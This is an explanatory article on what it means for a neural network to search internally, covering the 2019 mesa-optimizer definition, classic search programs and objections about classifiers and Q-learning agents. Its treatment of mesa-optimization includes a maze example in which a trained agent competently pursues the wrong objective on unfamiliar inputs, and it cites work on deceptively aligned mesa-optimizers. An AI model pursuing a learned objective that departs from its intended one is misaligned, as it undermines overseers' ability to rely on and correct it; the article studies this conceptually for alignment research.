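# Defining internal search in neural networks as generating, scoring and selecting candidates

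## What does it mean to say that a neural network searches internally?

A neural network searches internally if, while working on a single input, it produces several possible options, scores them against an objective and picks the one that scores best. Route planners and chess programs have long worked this way, using search procedures that programmers wrote by hand. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by changing them until the outputs come out right, so researchers have to find out afterwards how the network arrives at its outputs. It may have learned to compare options, or it may have learned heuristics, which are rules that lead from features of the input straight to an answer without comparing anything.

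Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give an influential definition of the difference in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system that searches an "optimizer".

### The 2019 definition

They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function, and if it contains that function in explicit form. An objective function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Each of the definition's four clauses rules something out or leaves something open.

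An internal search is one that the trained network itself runs. Training is also a search, usually by gradient descent, which moves step by step through possible settings of the weights towards lower error. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer, and they ask whether the network it produces runs a further search of its own. If it does, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from "mesa", which they give as Greek for "below" and as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, when the algorithm it has learned is an optimization algorithm, and not to a small agent inside it. To illustrate what this might look like, they point to TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built a tree search over future states into the network. A mesa-optimizer would have acquired something similar through training alone.

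A search needs a search space, which under this definition can consist of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar". (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.) This is broad enough to include both gradient descent, which searches over settings of the weights, and planning algorithms, which search over plans. The definition sets no minimum size for the space and doesn't specify whether the options must all be present at once or can come up one after another.

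The search looks for elements that score high, not necessarily highest, so a search that stops at a good option still qualifies. The definition has to allow this because the paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers, and gradient descent seldom finds the best possible weights. The scores must still affect the output.

The last clause, which requires the objective to be "explicitly represented within the system", is the most important and the least explained. The paper's glossary uses "internally-represented" instead, and neither wording comes with a test for finding such a function in a network. The authors contrast this kind of objective with the behavioral objective, which is the one a system's behaviour appears to serve. An observer can work out a behavioral objective for any system, even a brick, though the brick's is only the empty objective of doing exactly what it does. The mesa-objective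 is the one that a mesa-optimizer actually uses when it chooses between options.

### Bottle caps

The best-known example from Hubinger and colleagues is a bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. Its designer optimized it by searching through possible tools for the job. Hubinger and colleagues treat image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, the same way. Training has reduced the classifiers' errors, but they are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization". For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically implements, rather than on its input-output behaviour.

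The example comes from a conversation between the researchers Abram Demski and Daniel Filan. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan used it against definitions that consider only results. One such definition says that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would have been without the system. The cap meets this definition. Filan added his liver as a harder case, because one could reply that a cap is too simple to count and is better described as a "rigid object" than in terms of goals. A liver is complicated, and without one he would earn no money, so his bank balance is far higher than it would otherwise be. It still seems wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithms inside a system, ideally so that one could check for optimization before running the system.

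He did not have such a definition, and in a later review of his own post he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one. The 2019 paper also states that there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'", and that this, together with the difficulty of inspecting networks, makes it hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer.

Purposeful behaviour can mislead in more sophisticated systems too. In a 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. He guessed that the agents mostly ran on heuristics and did little internal search, even though anyone watching would say they were trying to win. He cautioned that it is difficult to speculate about the exact internals of such models.

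### Generate, score, select

The 2019 definition is easier to apply when split into three parts. A system searches if it generates options, scores them and selects among them by score. We can call this the generate-and-evaluate definition. Hubinger and colleagues do not list these parts themselves, and their phrase about searching through a space only implies the generating step.

A very small program has all three. Suppose it has to find the way from a house to a station. It lists three routes: over the bridge, through the town and along the river. It adds up the lengths of the stretches that make up each route and gets 9 kilometres for the bridge, 7 for the town and 8 for the river. Then it returns the shortest, the route through the town. The three routes are the candidates. The rule that adds up lengths is the evaluation function, and the comparison of totals at the end is the selection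 step. With a minus sign in front of each total, the shortest route becomes the one with the highest score, and mathematicians have a word for the highest-scoring option, or for the operation of picking it: the argmax. If C is the set of candidates and f the evaluation function, the program returns

argmax f(x), over all x in C.

A second program contains only the stored answer "through the town". Today both programs give the same output, so observing their output cannot distinguish them. But if roadworks close the town route and somebody removes it from the map that both programs receive, the first program returns the river route while the second still returns the town route. If the user wants the quickest route instead of the shortest, a programmer can replace kilometres with minutes in the first program without changing anything else, but the second program has no objective to replace.

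Stored answers and fixed rules sometimes work as well as search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, as Hubinger and colleagues note, so training need not produce a search for that game. They expected search to be useful where situations vary too much to prepare the answers in advance, because a search can work out the best action for the current situation.

Only what the parts do matters, not what a programmer names them. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" favours long paths and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes. The two mistakes cancel out, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger agreed that the program's real objective is the negative of the one labelled "my_utility".

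In the interview, Hubinger explained why he defines search by a network's internal structure, although behaviour is much easier to observe. He said that behaviour during training cannot distinguish a network that searches for ways to meet an objective from one whose heuristics happen to give the same results, and that the two may act very differently on unfamiliar inputs. The 2019 paper describes an agent trained on mazes in which every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the red objects with all the skill it acquired in training. A system with an internal objective could therefore competently pursue the wrong objective in situations that training did not cover. The argument assumes that a system which searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues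 thought this reasonable, but acknowledged in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such coherence.

### What there is inside a network

A network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the results to the next layer. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input. So if a network compares options for a particular input, its activations must represent those options.

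Most large language models are transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in detail in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original version). The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each block has two main components, attention and a feedforward network. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, in proportions that it computes from the vectors. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

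Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and the running total at a given position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write this out as a sum. In simplified notation, the stream after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ),

where h₀ is the vector at the start, and a and m are what the attention and feedforward components of each layer have added. Later layers can make use of anything that an earlier layer put there, so the stream works as a channel shared by all of them.

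After the last block, one more step converts the vector into logits, which are raw scores for each token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software that runs the model then either takes the token with the highest score (the argmax) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. To get the next token, the software appends this one to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of several hundred tokens takes several hundred forward passes.

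A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and carries activations from one step to the next, so it can run the same procedure again on an intermediate result. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so a procedure that needs repeating within one forward pass has to exist in several copies. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues thought recurrent networks were more likely than others to develop an internal search.

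### How researchers look inside

Activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, and people can learn very little by looking at them directly. Researchers therefore train probes, which are small models that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as the position of a piece on a game board. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that fact, but the network may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up on something that merely tends to accompany the fact. Early work on probes largely took for granted that networks use the information, as Belinkov observed in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

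To test for use, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change activations or weights and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component altogether. Activation patching, another common method, overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". When researchers copy in one activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model completes it with "Paris", so the activation was enough to change the answer in that sentence. A null result is harder to interpret. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may have a second route to the same answer, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*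 (2026) adds that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two places together.

The two methods can give conflicting results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts squares and rectangles in simple images. In the final layers, probes on the image regions containing objects recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those regions no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but patching a single object's region could change the answer from 1 to 2. The network was small and its task artificial, but the same caution applies to search. Finding several possible moves in a network's activations with a probe does not show that they are candidates in a search, because the network may never compare them.

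The route program keeps its candidates in a list and its objective in a line of code that adds up lengths, so anyone who opens the file can point to both. A neural network's file contains only weights, and running the network produces only activations. No part of either is labelled as the candidates or the objective. Anyone who claims that a network searches therefore has to say where the candidates are in the activations and where in the network to find the objective that scores them.

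## Where does the idea of search as generating and testing come from?

Programmers were writing software that generates and tests options decades before anyone asked whether a neural network might learn to do so. The artificial intelligence pioneers Newell and Simon gave the classic account in 1976, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They wrote that stating a problem means specifying a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces possible ones. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test.

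A test of this kind has only two possible results, yes or no, and in many problems that is too little information to guide the search. A chess program can easily check for checkmate, but the check doesn't help it choose an opening move. The program can also generate moves, but it can't generate only winning ones. Chess programs therefore generate various moves and use approximate measures to estimate how likely each is to lead to a win. The moves are the candidates, the approximate measure is the evaluation function, and selection takes the move with the best estimate. A yes-or-no test is the simplest evaluation function, with only two possible scores.

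Newell and Simon proposed that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search. They generate possible solutions and keep modifying them until one passes a test, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to decide what to try next. Heuristics in this older sense guide a search instead of replacing it. Without them, the number of options soon becomes unmanageable. If every chess position allowed 30 moves, there would be 810,000 different sequences of four moves.

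### Complete and partial candidates

DENDRAL, a set of programs that a team at Stanford University began in the mid-1960s, applied the method to chemistry. A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. One source of evidence is a mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into inside an instrument. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes DENDRAL's three stages. A planner uses the data to rule out whole classes of structures, and a generator then lists every remaining structure exactly once. A tester predicts the spectrum each structure would produce, compares it with the measured one and rejects structures that fit badly. The chemist receives an ordered list of the rest.

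The candidates here are molecular structures, scored by how well their predicted spectra match the measured ones. The original generator used no chemistry except valence, the number of bonds each kind of atom can form. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum compared it to the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves.

DENDRAL's generator produces only complete answers, while many other programs build an answer in steps and examine incomplete ones along the way. Lindsay and colleagues reserved the word "search" for this stepwise exploration and considered it fundamentally different from generate-and-test. The 2019 definition of an optimizer doesn't make this distinction, and the best-known search algorithms in computer science work mostly with incomplete answers.

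One of them is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. Take the puzzle in which 15 numbered tiles sit in a four-by-four frame and the player slides them into the one gap until they are in order. A program can keep a list of the positions it has reached, but it has to decide which of them to continue from. An older method, best-first search, continues from the position that appears closest to the goal. A* also takes account of the moves already made, and gives each position n the score

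f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n and h(n) is an estimate of how many are still needed. A common estimate adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place. Suppose that one position took 10 moves to reach and has an estimate of 14, while another took 16 moves and has an estimate of 10. Best-first search continues from the position with the estimate of 10. A* continues from the other one, because its total is 24 rather than 26.

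A* repeats this choice, adding the positions one move further on, until it picks the goal. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so the estimate is never too high, and no solution along a route can be shorter than that route's score. So when A* picks the goal, no unfinished route can lead to a shorter solution. The candidates are partial solutions, f scores them, and A* repeatedly selects which one to extend next.

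Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, makes two kinds of choice. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, describe the standard procedure. The program builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. In each simulation it starts at the root and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated. It estimates the value of this position, either by playing on to the end or with a trained network, and then goes back up the path and updates the average result Q of every move on it:

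Q ← Q + (R − Q) / (N + 1),

where R is the new result and N is the number of earlier tries. If a move has an average of 0.5 after three tries and the next simulation returns 0.9, the average rises to 0.6. A widely used rule for choosing which move to follow takes the argmax, over the moves a that are possible in position s, of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

N(s) counts visits to the position and N(s, a) counts tries of the move. The second term is large for moves that the program has rarely tried, so the program returns to a move that did badly once. The constant c sets the weight of this term.

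When the simulations are over, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The scores affect this choice only indirectly, because the rule sends most simulations to moves with high averages. The most-tried move usually has the highest average score too. But a definition of search should require only that the scores influence the choice, directly or indirectly, because requiring the program to choose the highest-scoring candidate would exclude one of the standard search algorithms.

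### Moving knowledge into the generator

How much a test has to do depends on how good the generator is. The eight queens puzzle allows an exact comparison of generators. The goal is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Wirth used the puzzle to teach program design in his 1971 paper *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement*.

The crudest program tests every way of placing the queens on eight squares, which is more than four billion boards, of which 92 are solutions. Wirth's first improvement, which he called preselection, is to split the condition p that a solution must meet into two parts, q and r. The generator produces only boards that satisfy r, so the test need only check q. If r requires one queen in each column, there are eight choices in each of eight columns, or 8⁸ boards. If r also requires one queen in each row, the first column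 has eight choices, the second seven and so on, which makes 8! boards.

| What the generator ensures | Boards it can produce | What the test must check | Share that are solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight queens on different squares | 4,426,165,368 | Columns, rows, diagonals | 1 in 48 million |
| One queen per column | 16,777,216 | Rows, diagonals | 1 in 182,000 |
| One queen per column and per row | 40,320 | Diagonals | 1 in 438 |
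| No queen attacks another | 92 | Nothing | All |

If a generator produces only correct solutions, testing them is unnecessary. Such a generator is easy to write for the eight queens puzzle if one solution is enough. It puts the queens, from left to right, in rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7 and 5. Similar recipes work for every larger board, and a program that follows one doesn't compare any candidates.

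Wirth chose to test incomplete boards. His program adds queens one column at a time, and when a column has no safe square, it goes back and moves an earlier queen. It finds a solution after testing 876 partial boards. He estimated that a person checking one board per second would need 15 minutes to do this, compared with 280 hours to check complete boards with one queen per column.

All these programs can place the eight queens on the same squares, although some test millions of boards and one tests none. A system may also fall between these extremes and compare a few options that a good generator has already narrowed down, so the question of whether a system searches has more than two possible answers.

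The DENDRAL team also moved knowledge into an earlier step of their program in their work on amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. The program originally had five parts, including one for predicting spectra and one for scoring. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, Buchs, Delfino and colleagues used only the planner and the generator, because they had put everything they knew about the spectra of amines into the planner. The planner started with 31 possible arrangements of atoms around the nitrogen and eliminated those that conflicted with the data. For tri-n-hexylamine, this reduced the possible structures from 2,156,010 to 240, and data from a second kind of instrument left only the correct one. In tests on 91 spectra, the final list always included the correct structure.

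This program tested small pieces of molecules before it built any whole ones. No part of it scored finished structures, so someone who looked only for that step would wrongly conclude that it did no testing. Lindsay and colleagues thought it worthwhile to apply constraints early, but added that this is not always possible or desirable.

Newell and Simon illustrated an extreme case of the idea with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try one number after another for X. A better program subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Each step removes a difference between the current equation and the form "X = …", so the program never generates an expression that it has to reject. Newell and Simon still called this search, with a tree that has a single branch at every point, but it is disputed whether a process without alternatives counts as search.

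They concluded more generally that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. Masters needed so few because they recognized perhaps 50,000 patterns on the board and knew which moves suited each. Training could give a neural network a similar ability, and a network that proposes only good moves may have little left to compare.

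Lindsay and colleagues warned that people can force almost any problem into a generate-and-test framework, whether or not this is helpful. For example, one could imagine differentiating a polynomial by searching through all polynomials for the right one, but the usual method computes the answer directly. Being able to describe a task in terms of candidates and tests is no evidence that a system carries it out that way.

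### What a handwritten program guarantees

Like the route program, Wirth's finished program keeps its options separate from its test. One procedure checks whether a square is under attack and stores the answer in a variable called "safe". The program stores the queens' positions elsewhere. It calls the same procedure for every square it tries, so changing the procedure changes the test for all squares.

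Training does not guarantee that a network will represent an option and its score in separate activations, or that it will use the same weights to evaluate every option. If it used different weights for different options, changing how it evaluated one would not affect the others. It would then be unclear whether the network had one evaluation function, several or none.

Designers can build the parts into a network themselves, as Guez and colleagues did. Their MCTSnet follows the steps of Monte Carlo tree search, but where the standard algorithm stores an average and a visit count for each position, it stores a vector of 128 numbers. Four smaller networks take over the work of the handwritten rules:

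- an embedding network computes the vector for a new position;
- a simulation policy chooses which move to follow;
- a backup network updates a position's vector using the vector of the position after it;
- a readout network turns the vector at the root into probabilities for the next move.

The same embedding and backup weights apply at every position in the tree. The designers fixed the order of these steps and supplied an exact simulator of the game, and the weights came from training.

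The researchers tested MCTSnet on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network learned to imitate the moves of a standard tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. With only 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. A standard tree search with a learned value function solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed 20 times as many to catch up. A stronger version of the tree search, which also had a learned policy for suggesting moves, solved about 65%. The researchers also trained a network of the same design with a sham simulator in which moves changed nothing. It performed worse, so the real MCTSnet must have been using the results of its simulations.

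The candidates in an MCTSnet are easy to identify because the software keeps a separate vector for each position. The scores are harder to identify because none of the 128 numbers in a vector has to represent the position's value. The simulation policy computes a logit for each move, but only to decide where to search next, and the readout network makes the final choice from the root's vector alone. So even though people designed this search, it takes further investigation to find out what the network's evaluation consists of and where it ends and selection begins.

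### Selection and control

The search programs described so far can try an option, estimate how good it is and discard it. A heat-seeking missile cannot do this with its flight path. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argued that people call both kinds of system "optimizers" but should distinguish them. In his terms, a selection process can produce any option in its search space and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. A control process follows a single path, and the alternatives remain hypothetical. The missile gets some information from its sensors as it flies, but every adjustment counts and affects which adjustments are possible later.

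Demski wrote in response to the 2019 definition, which he said covers selection and leaves out control. A controller can work without a search or an explicit objective. A thermostat usually stores a target temperature, but it switches the heating on or off according to its sensor, without comparing plans. A guided missile may contain a model of where its target is and still steer by fixed formulas. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target represented inside them. The definition excludes all of these along with the bottle cap. Demski doubted that this was obviously the right choice, since a controller can also pursue something powerfully, but he did not call it a mistake.

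A chess program belongs to both groups. Over the course of a game it is a controller, because it cannot take back a move and each move changes what it can do afterwards. While choosing a move it is a selector, because it tries many moves on an internal board and evaluates each one. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers. A search can also contain a controller. The search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and since every evaluation uses computing time, that choice is a control problem. The simulation policy of an MCTSnet is a learned solution to it.

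Demski did not formally define the two terms and said he was still somewhat confused about them. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth suggested that the important distinction is usually between searching over options in the world and searching over options in a model of it. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can put the rocks on a balance one at a time and keep the best so far, or they can weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers. A standard network cannot try things out in the world during a forward pass, so any search it runs there must be over options in a model.

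The resources needed to evaluate options also matter. If evaluation takes almost none, a program can check every option and return the best. Demski pointed out that selection turns into control as the resources needed grow without limit. The system can no longer reject options based on feedback, so it must produce a single good one, as the recipe for the eight queens does.

The most basic selection process on Demski's list is a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others. He considered its power to optimize limited because it has only one iteration. A filter can return nothing better than the best option it receives. If it receives ten random boards with one queen in each column, the chance that any of them solves the puzzle is about 1 in 18,000. Natural selection also filters, but the survivors reproduce, so the results of one round shape the options in the next. Demski still counted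 a filter as a weak kind of selection because it has a set of options and a test that decides between them.

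## Does every classifier that picks its highest score count as searching?

Hubinger and colleagues did not count ordinary image classifiers as optimizers. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation of their paper on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about a network that tells dogs from cats, calling it "not an optimizer" because it doesn't plan and only executes learned behaviours, like an insect. But the last step of such a network looks a lot like search under the generate-and-evaluate definition, because the network scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. If this is enough for a search, nearly every classifier searches, and the definition fails to separate search from ordinary computation. We can call this the triviality objection.

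### One function, two descriptions

Suppose a classifier has three labels: cat, dog and bird. Its earlier layers turn a picture into two numbers, or features, x and y, which can be positive or negative. The last layer holds a pair of weights for each label: (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, 1) for bird. To score a label, it multiplies the features by that label's weights and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. This gives

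cat = x, dog = y, bird = x + y.

| Features (x, y) | Cat | Dog | Bird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Bird |
| (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | Cat |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 | Dog |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −3 | Dog |

Read literally, the three labels are candidates, the dot products evaluate them, and the argmax selects one.

A programmer could replace the last layer with two rules. The new program answers "bird" if both features are positive. Otherwise, it answers "cat" if x is larger and "dog" if y is larger. The rules work because x + y is greater than x exactly when y is positive, and greater than y exactly when x is positive. Apart from ties, they give the same answer as the three scores for every picture. For (2, 1), the new program checks two signs and answers "bird" without computing the score of 3. The same function can therefore be described as scoring three candidates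 or as following rules that never score "bird".

Hubinger and colleagues define search by the algorithm a system runs, not by its outputs. The two programs run different algorithms, so one could search while the other doesn't. But the classifier runs the first algorithm, since it computes three scores and something compares them, so a literal reading of its internal structure supports the objection. Many classifiers output only the scores and leave the argmax to the surrounding software, but this doesn't weaken the objection much. A designer can move that one line of code into the network, and it would be odd if this turned a network that doesn't search into one that does.

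### Who has raised the objection

This question has come up repeatedly in online discussions of the 2019 definition. On one forum, a reader asked the author of a post on the subject how "running a search" differs from "applying a bunch of rules". The reader pointed out that an algorithm for recognizing cats could probably be described as a search over some space. Conversely, a program that searches a maze could be said to apply the rule "return the shortest path to the red door". The author replied that he had a distinction in mind when he wrote the post, but didn't know a simple way to state it.

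*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, extends the problem to parts of networks. It says one could argue that a transformer's attention layer searches, because it scans many inputs and gives them different weights. The same goes for sparse linear regression, a standard statistical method that fits a formula to data using few variables. The post calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers, but concedes that it "might technically fulfill the criterion".

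The objection also has a formal version. An energy-based model assigns a number, called an energy, to each combination of things, with low energies for combinations that fit together well. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) showed in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that one can read any standard classifier this way without changing it. The energy of a picture and a label is simply the label's logit with a minus sign:

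E(picture, label) = −logit(label).

In the example, the features (2, 1) give energies of −2 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for bird, so the classifier answers bird, the label with the lowest energy. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) describe inference in energy-based models in general as "searching for compatible configurations", and they include ordinary classifiers among these models.

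Describing the classifier in terms of energy doesn't change its arithmetic, so it can't turn the classifier into a search. But the energy function can also be used in a different procedure. Grathwohl and colleagues trained networks to assign sensible energies to whole pictures as well as labels. They then generated pictures by starting from random noise and changing it repeatedly, mostly in the direction that lowered the energy. The same network scored a few labels in a single pass and guided a process of many steps through the space of possible pictures. Dai and Du treat the energy function and the procedure that finds low energies as separate choices, so on their account, a function that scores options does not determine how a system arrives at one of them.

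### Must the candidates be new?

The classifier's labels are fixed in its weights before it receives a picture. One could therefore require a search to produce its candidates for each input. This requirement fits Demski's *Selection vs Control*, in which selection processes produce options and get feedback on them. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, find a similar pattern in Monte Carlo tree search and A*.

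The requirement excludes every classifier with a fixed list of labels, including the cat, dog and bird classifier, but it doesn't exclude attention. An attention layer computes a vector from the text at each position, then scores these vectors by their dot products with another vector computed from the current position. Both the options and the scores are therefore new for each input. The layer usually blends several positions, but if one score is far above the others, nearly all the weight goes to that position. Anyone who wanted to keep classifiers out of the definition would probably not want to let in every attention layer.

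The requirement also seems to exclude some real searches. A program might play a video game with four buttons by simulating the next thousand frames for each button, then pressing the one that led to the most points. This is a search by any ordinary standard, even though the four buttons are written into the program and never change. One could answer that the candidates are the simulated futures, which are new each time, rather than the buttons. The program would then meet the requirement, but the important difference would become how it evaluates the options rather than where they come from.

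### Must the scores predict consequences?

The game program scores a button by predicting what would happen if the program pressed it. The classifier's score of 3 for "bird" measures only how well the label fits the picture, not what would happen if the classifier output "bird". So perhaps a search must score its options by their predicted consequences. This requirement would exclude both classifiers and attention layers.

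A definition of search that requires forecasts would exclude too much. Wirth's program for the eight queens puzzle searches for a solution by checking whether queens attack each other, which is a fact about the board and not a forecast. At best, the requirement picks out planning, which is one kind of search.

The requirement that scores predict the value of each answer is also easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of x, "dog" a score of y and "bird" a score of x + y, and somebody offers to pay it those same amounts for those answers. Its scores now perfectly predict what each answer will earn, but only because the payments were chosen to match them. Nothing inside the classifier has changed. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) shows more generally that, for any language model, there is some reward under which its logits are the optimal values of the possible next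 tokens, in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a related idea, which is to read the outputs of networks that end in a softmax as estimates of how valuable each choice is instead of as probabilities.

The requirement is meaningful only if the consequences are defined in advance, for example as the points a game awards, so that we can compare the predictions with what happens. The classifier then fails because its choices earn no reward, but a well-known type of game-playing network passes.

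### An agent that scores every action

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained networks to play seven Atari games from the images on the screen. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates a Q-value for each action the agent can take. The Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for occasional random moves that help it explore.

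A DQN has candidates (between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game), scores that estimate their consequences, and an argmax. It meets all three parts of the generate-and-evaluate definition and the extra requirement about consequences. But it is built almost like an image classifier. The input is four recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Two layers detect visual patterns, a third combines them into 256 features, and the last computes one dot product per action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the code for a larger version, in which a single line defines the last layer, which turns 512 features into one number per action.

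If we rename cat, dog and bird as left, right and fire, the earlier example becomes the last layer of a tiny DQN. The same rules still work. The agent fires if both features are positive, and otherwise moves left or right depending on which feature is larger. The scores now predict rewards, but the agent could still choose an action without comparing all three actions.

The information about consequences enters the weights during training. After each action, the training software computes a target for the Q-value of that action:

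target = r + γ · max Q(next situation, next action).

Here r is the reward from the action, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over all the actions available next. If firing earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next situation has a Q-value of 5, and γ is 0.9, then the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network had predicted 5, training adjusts its weights so that it predicts a slightly higher value next time. After millions of such adjustments, the network can estimate the value of firing from the screen, without working out what will happen next. Mnih and colleagues call the method "model-free" because it never explicitly builds a model of the game.

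*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, classes both such agents and classifiers as amortized optimizers for this reason. They use a lot of compute during training to learn a mapping from inputs to good answers, and afterwards produce each answer in one forward pass, which takes little compute. A direct optimizer, such as Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of options for its current situation and can improve its answer given more time. On this view, a DQN does not search when it plays, even though it predicts the consequences of every action.

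This plausibly describes the networks that Mnih and colleagues trained, but the training method doesn't guarantee it. TreeQN also estimates Q-values, but it computes them with a built-in tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently powerful DQN might learn a similar algorithm on its own. The Conjecture post also says that a direct optimizer could form inside an amortized one, though the fixed length of a forward pass would probably make this difficult.

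Two agents could have the same actions, the same kind of last layer and nearly the same Q-values, but compute those values differently. One might get the value of "fire" from features such as an enemy being directly overhead, while the other gets it by comparing several sequences of future moves. Both agents end with an argmax, so if only the second agent searches, the difference must be in how they compute their scores.

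The number of passes is also a poor guide to whether a network is searching. Mnih and colleagues point out that some earlier networks took an action as part of their input, so the software had to run them once for every action. Their own network has a separate output for each action so that one pass is enough. The older arrangement looks more like a search, since the software tries "left", then "right", and gets a number each time, but both kinds of network can learn the same Q-values.

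A chess program from Google DeepMind uses the older arrangement. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on positions that the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated. In one version, the network receives a position and a legal move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The software runs the network on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the best estimate. This version reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against humans. In another version, the software applies each legal move to the board, and the network evaluates the position the opponent would face.

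Ruoss and colleagues call these programs "searchless" because they don't explore sequences of moves as Stockfish does. A chess programmer could also call the second one a search that is one move deep. Either way, the software supplies the moves and compares the results, and the network only evaluates. The 2019 definition is about internal search, so the loop in the software doesn't show whether the network searches while it produces a single estimate.

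### Large or dangerous sets of options

When the forum reader asked how search differs from applying rules, the author's best suggestion was that search has a very large set of possible outputs, some of them harmful. A classifier with three labels fails both parts of this test, as does a DQN with 18 actions in a harmless video game.

But a search can be small. The route program compares three routes, and a program that searches every possible continuation of a tic-tac-toe game never has more than nine moves to choose from. A simple scoring layer can also have many options. In a third version of the chess program, the network receives only a position, and its last layer is that of a classifier with 1,968 labels. It assigns a probability to every move that can be written in standard computer notation, although most of these moves are illegal in any given position.

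Harm depends on what people connect a system to. If somebody wires the output "bird" to the floodgates of a dam, one of the classifier's options becomes very harmful, but the classifier still computes x + y. A chess engine may examine millions of positions without considering a dangerous option. The forum author offered the criterion as a necessary condition for a system to be dangerous, which it may well be.

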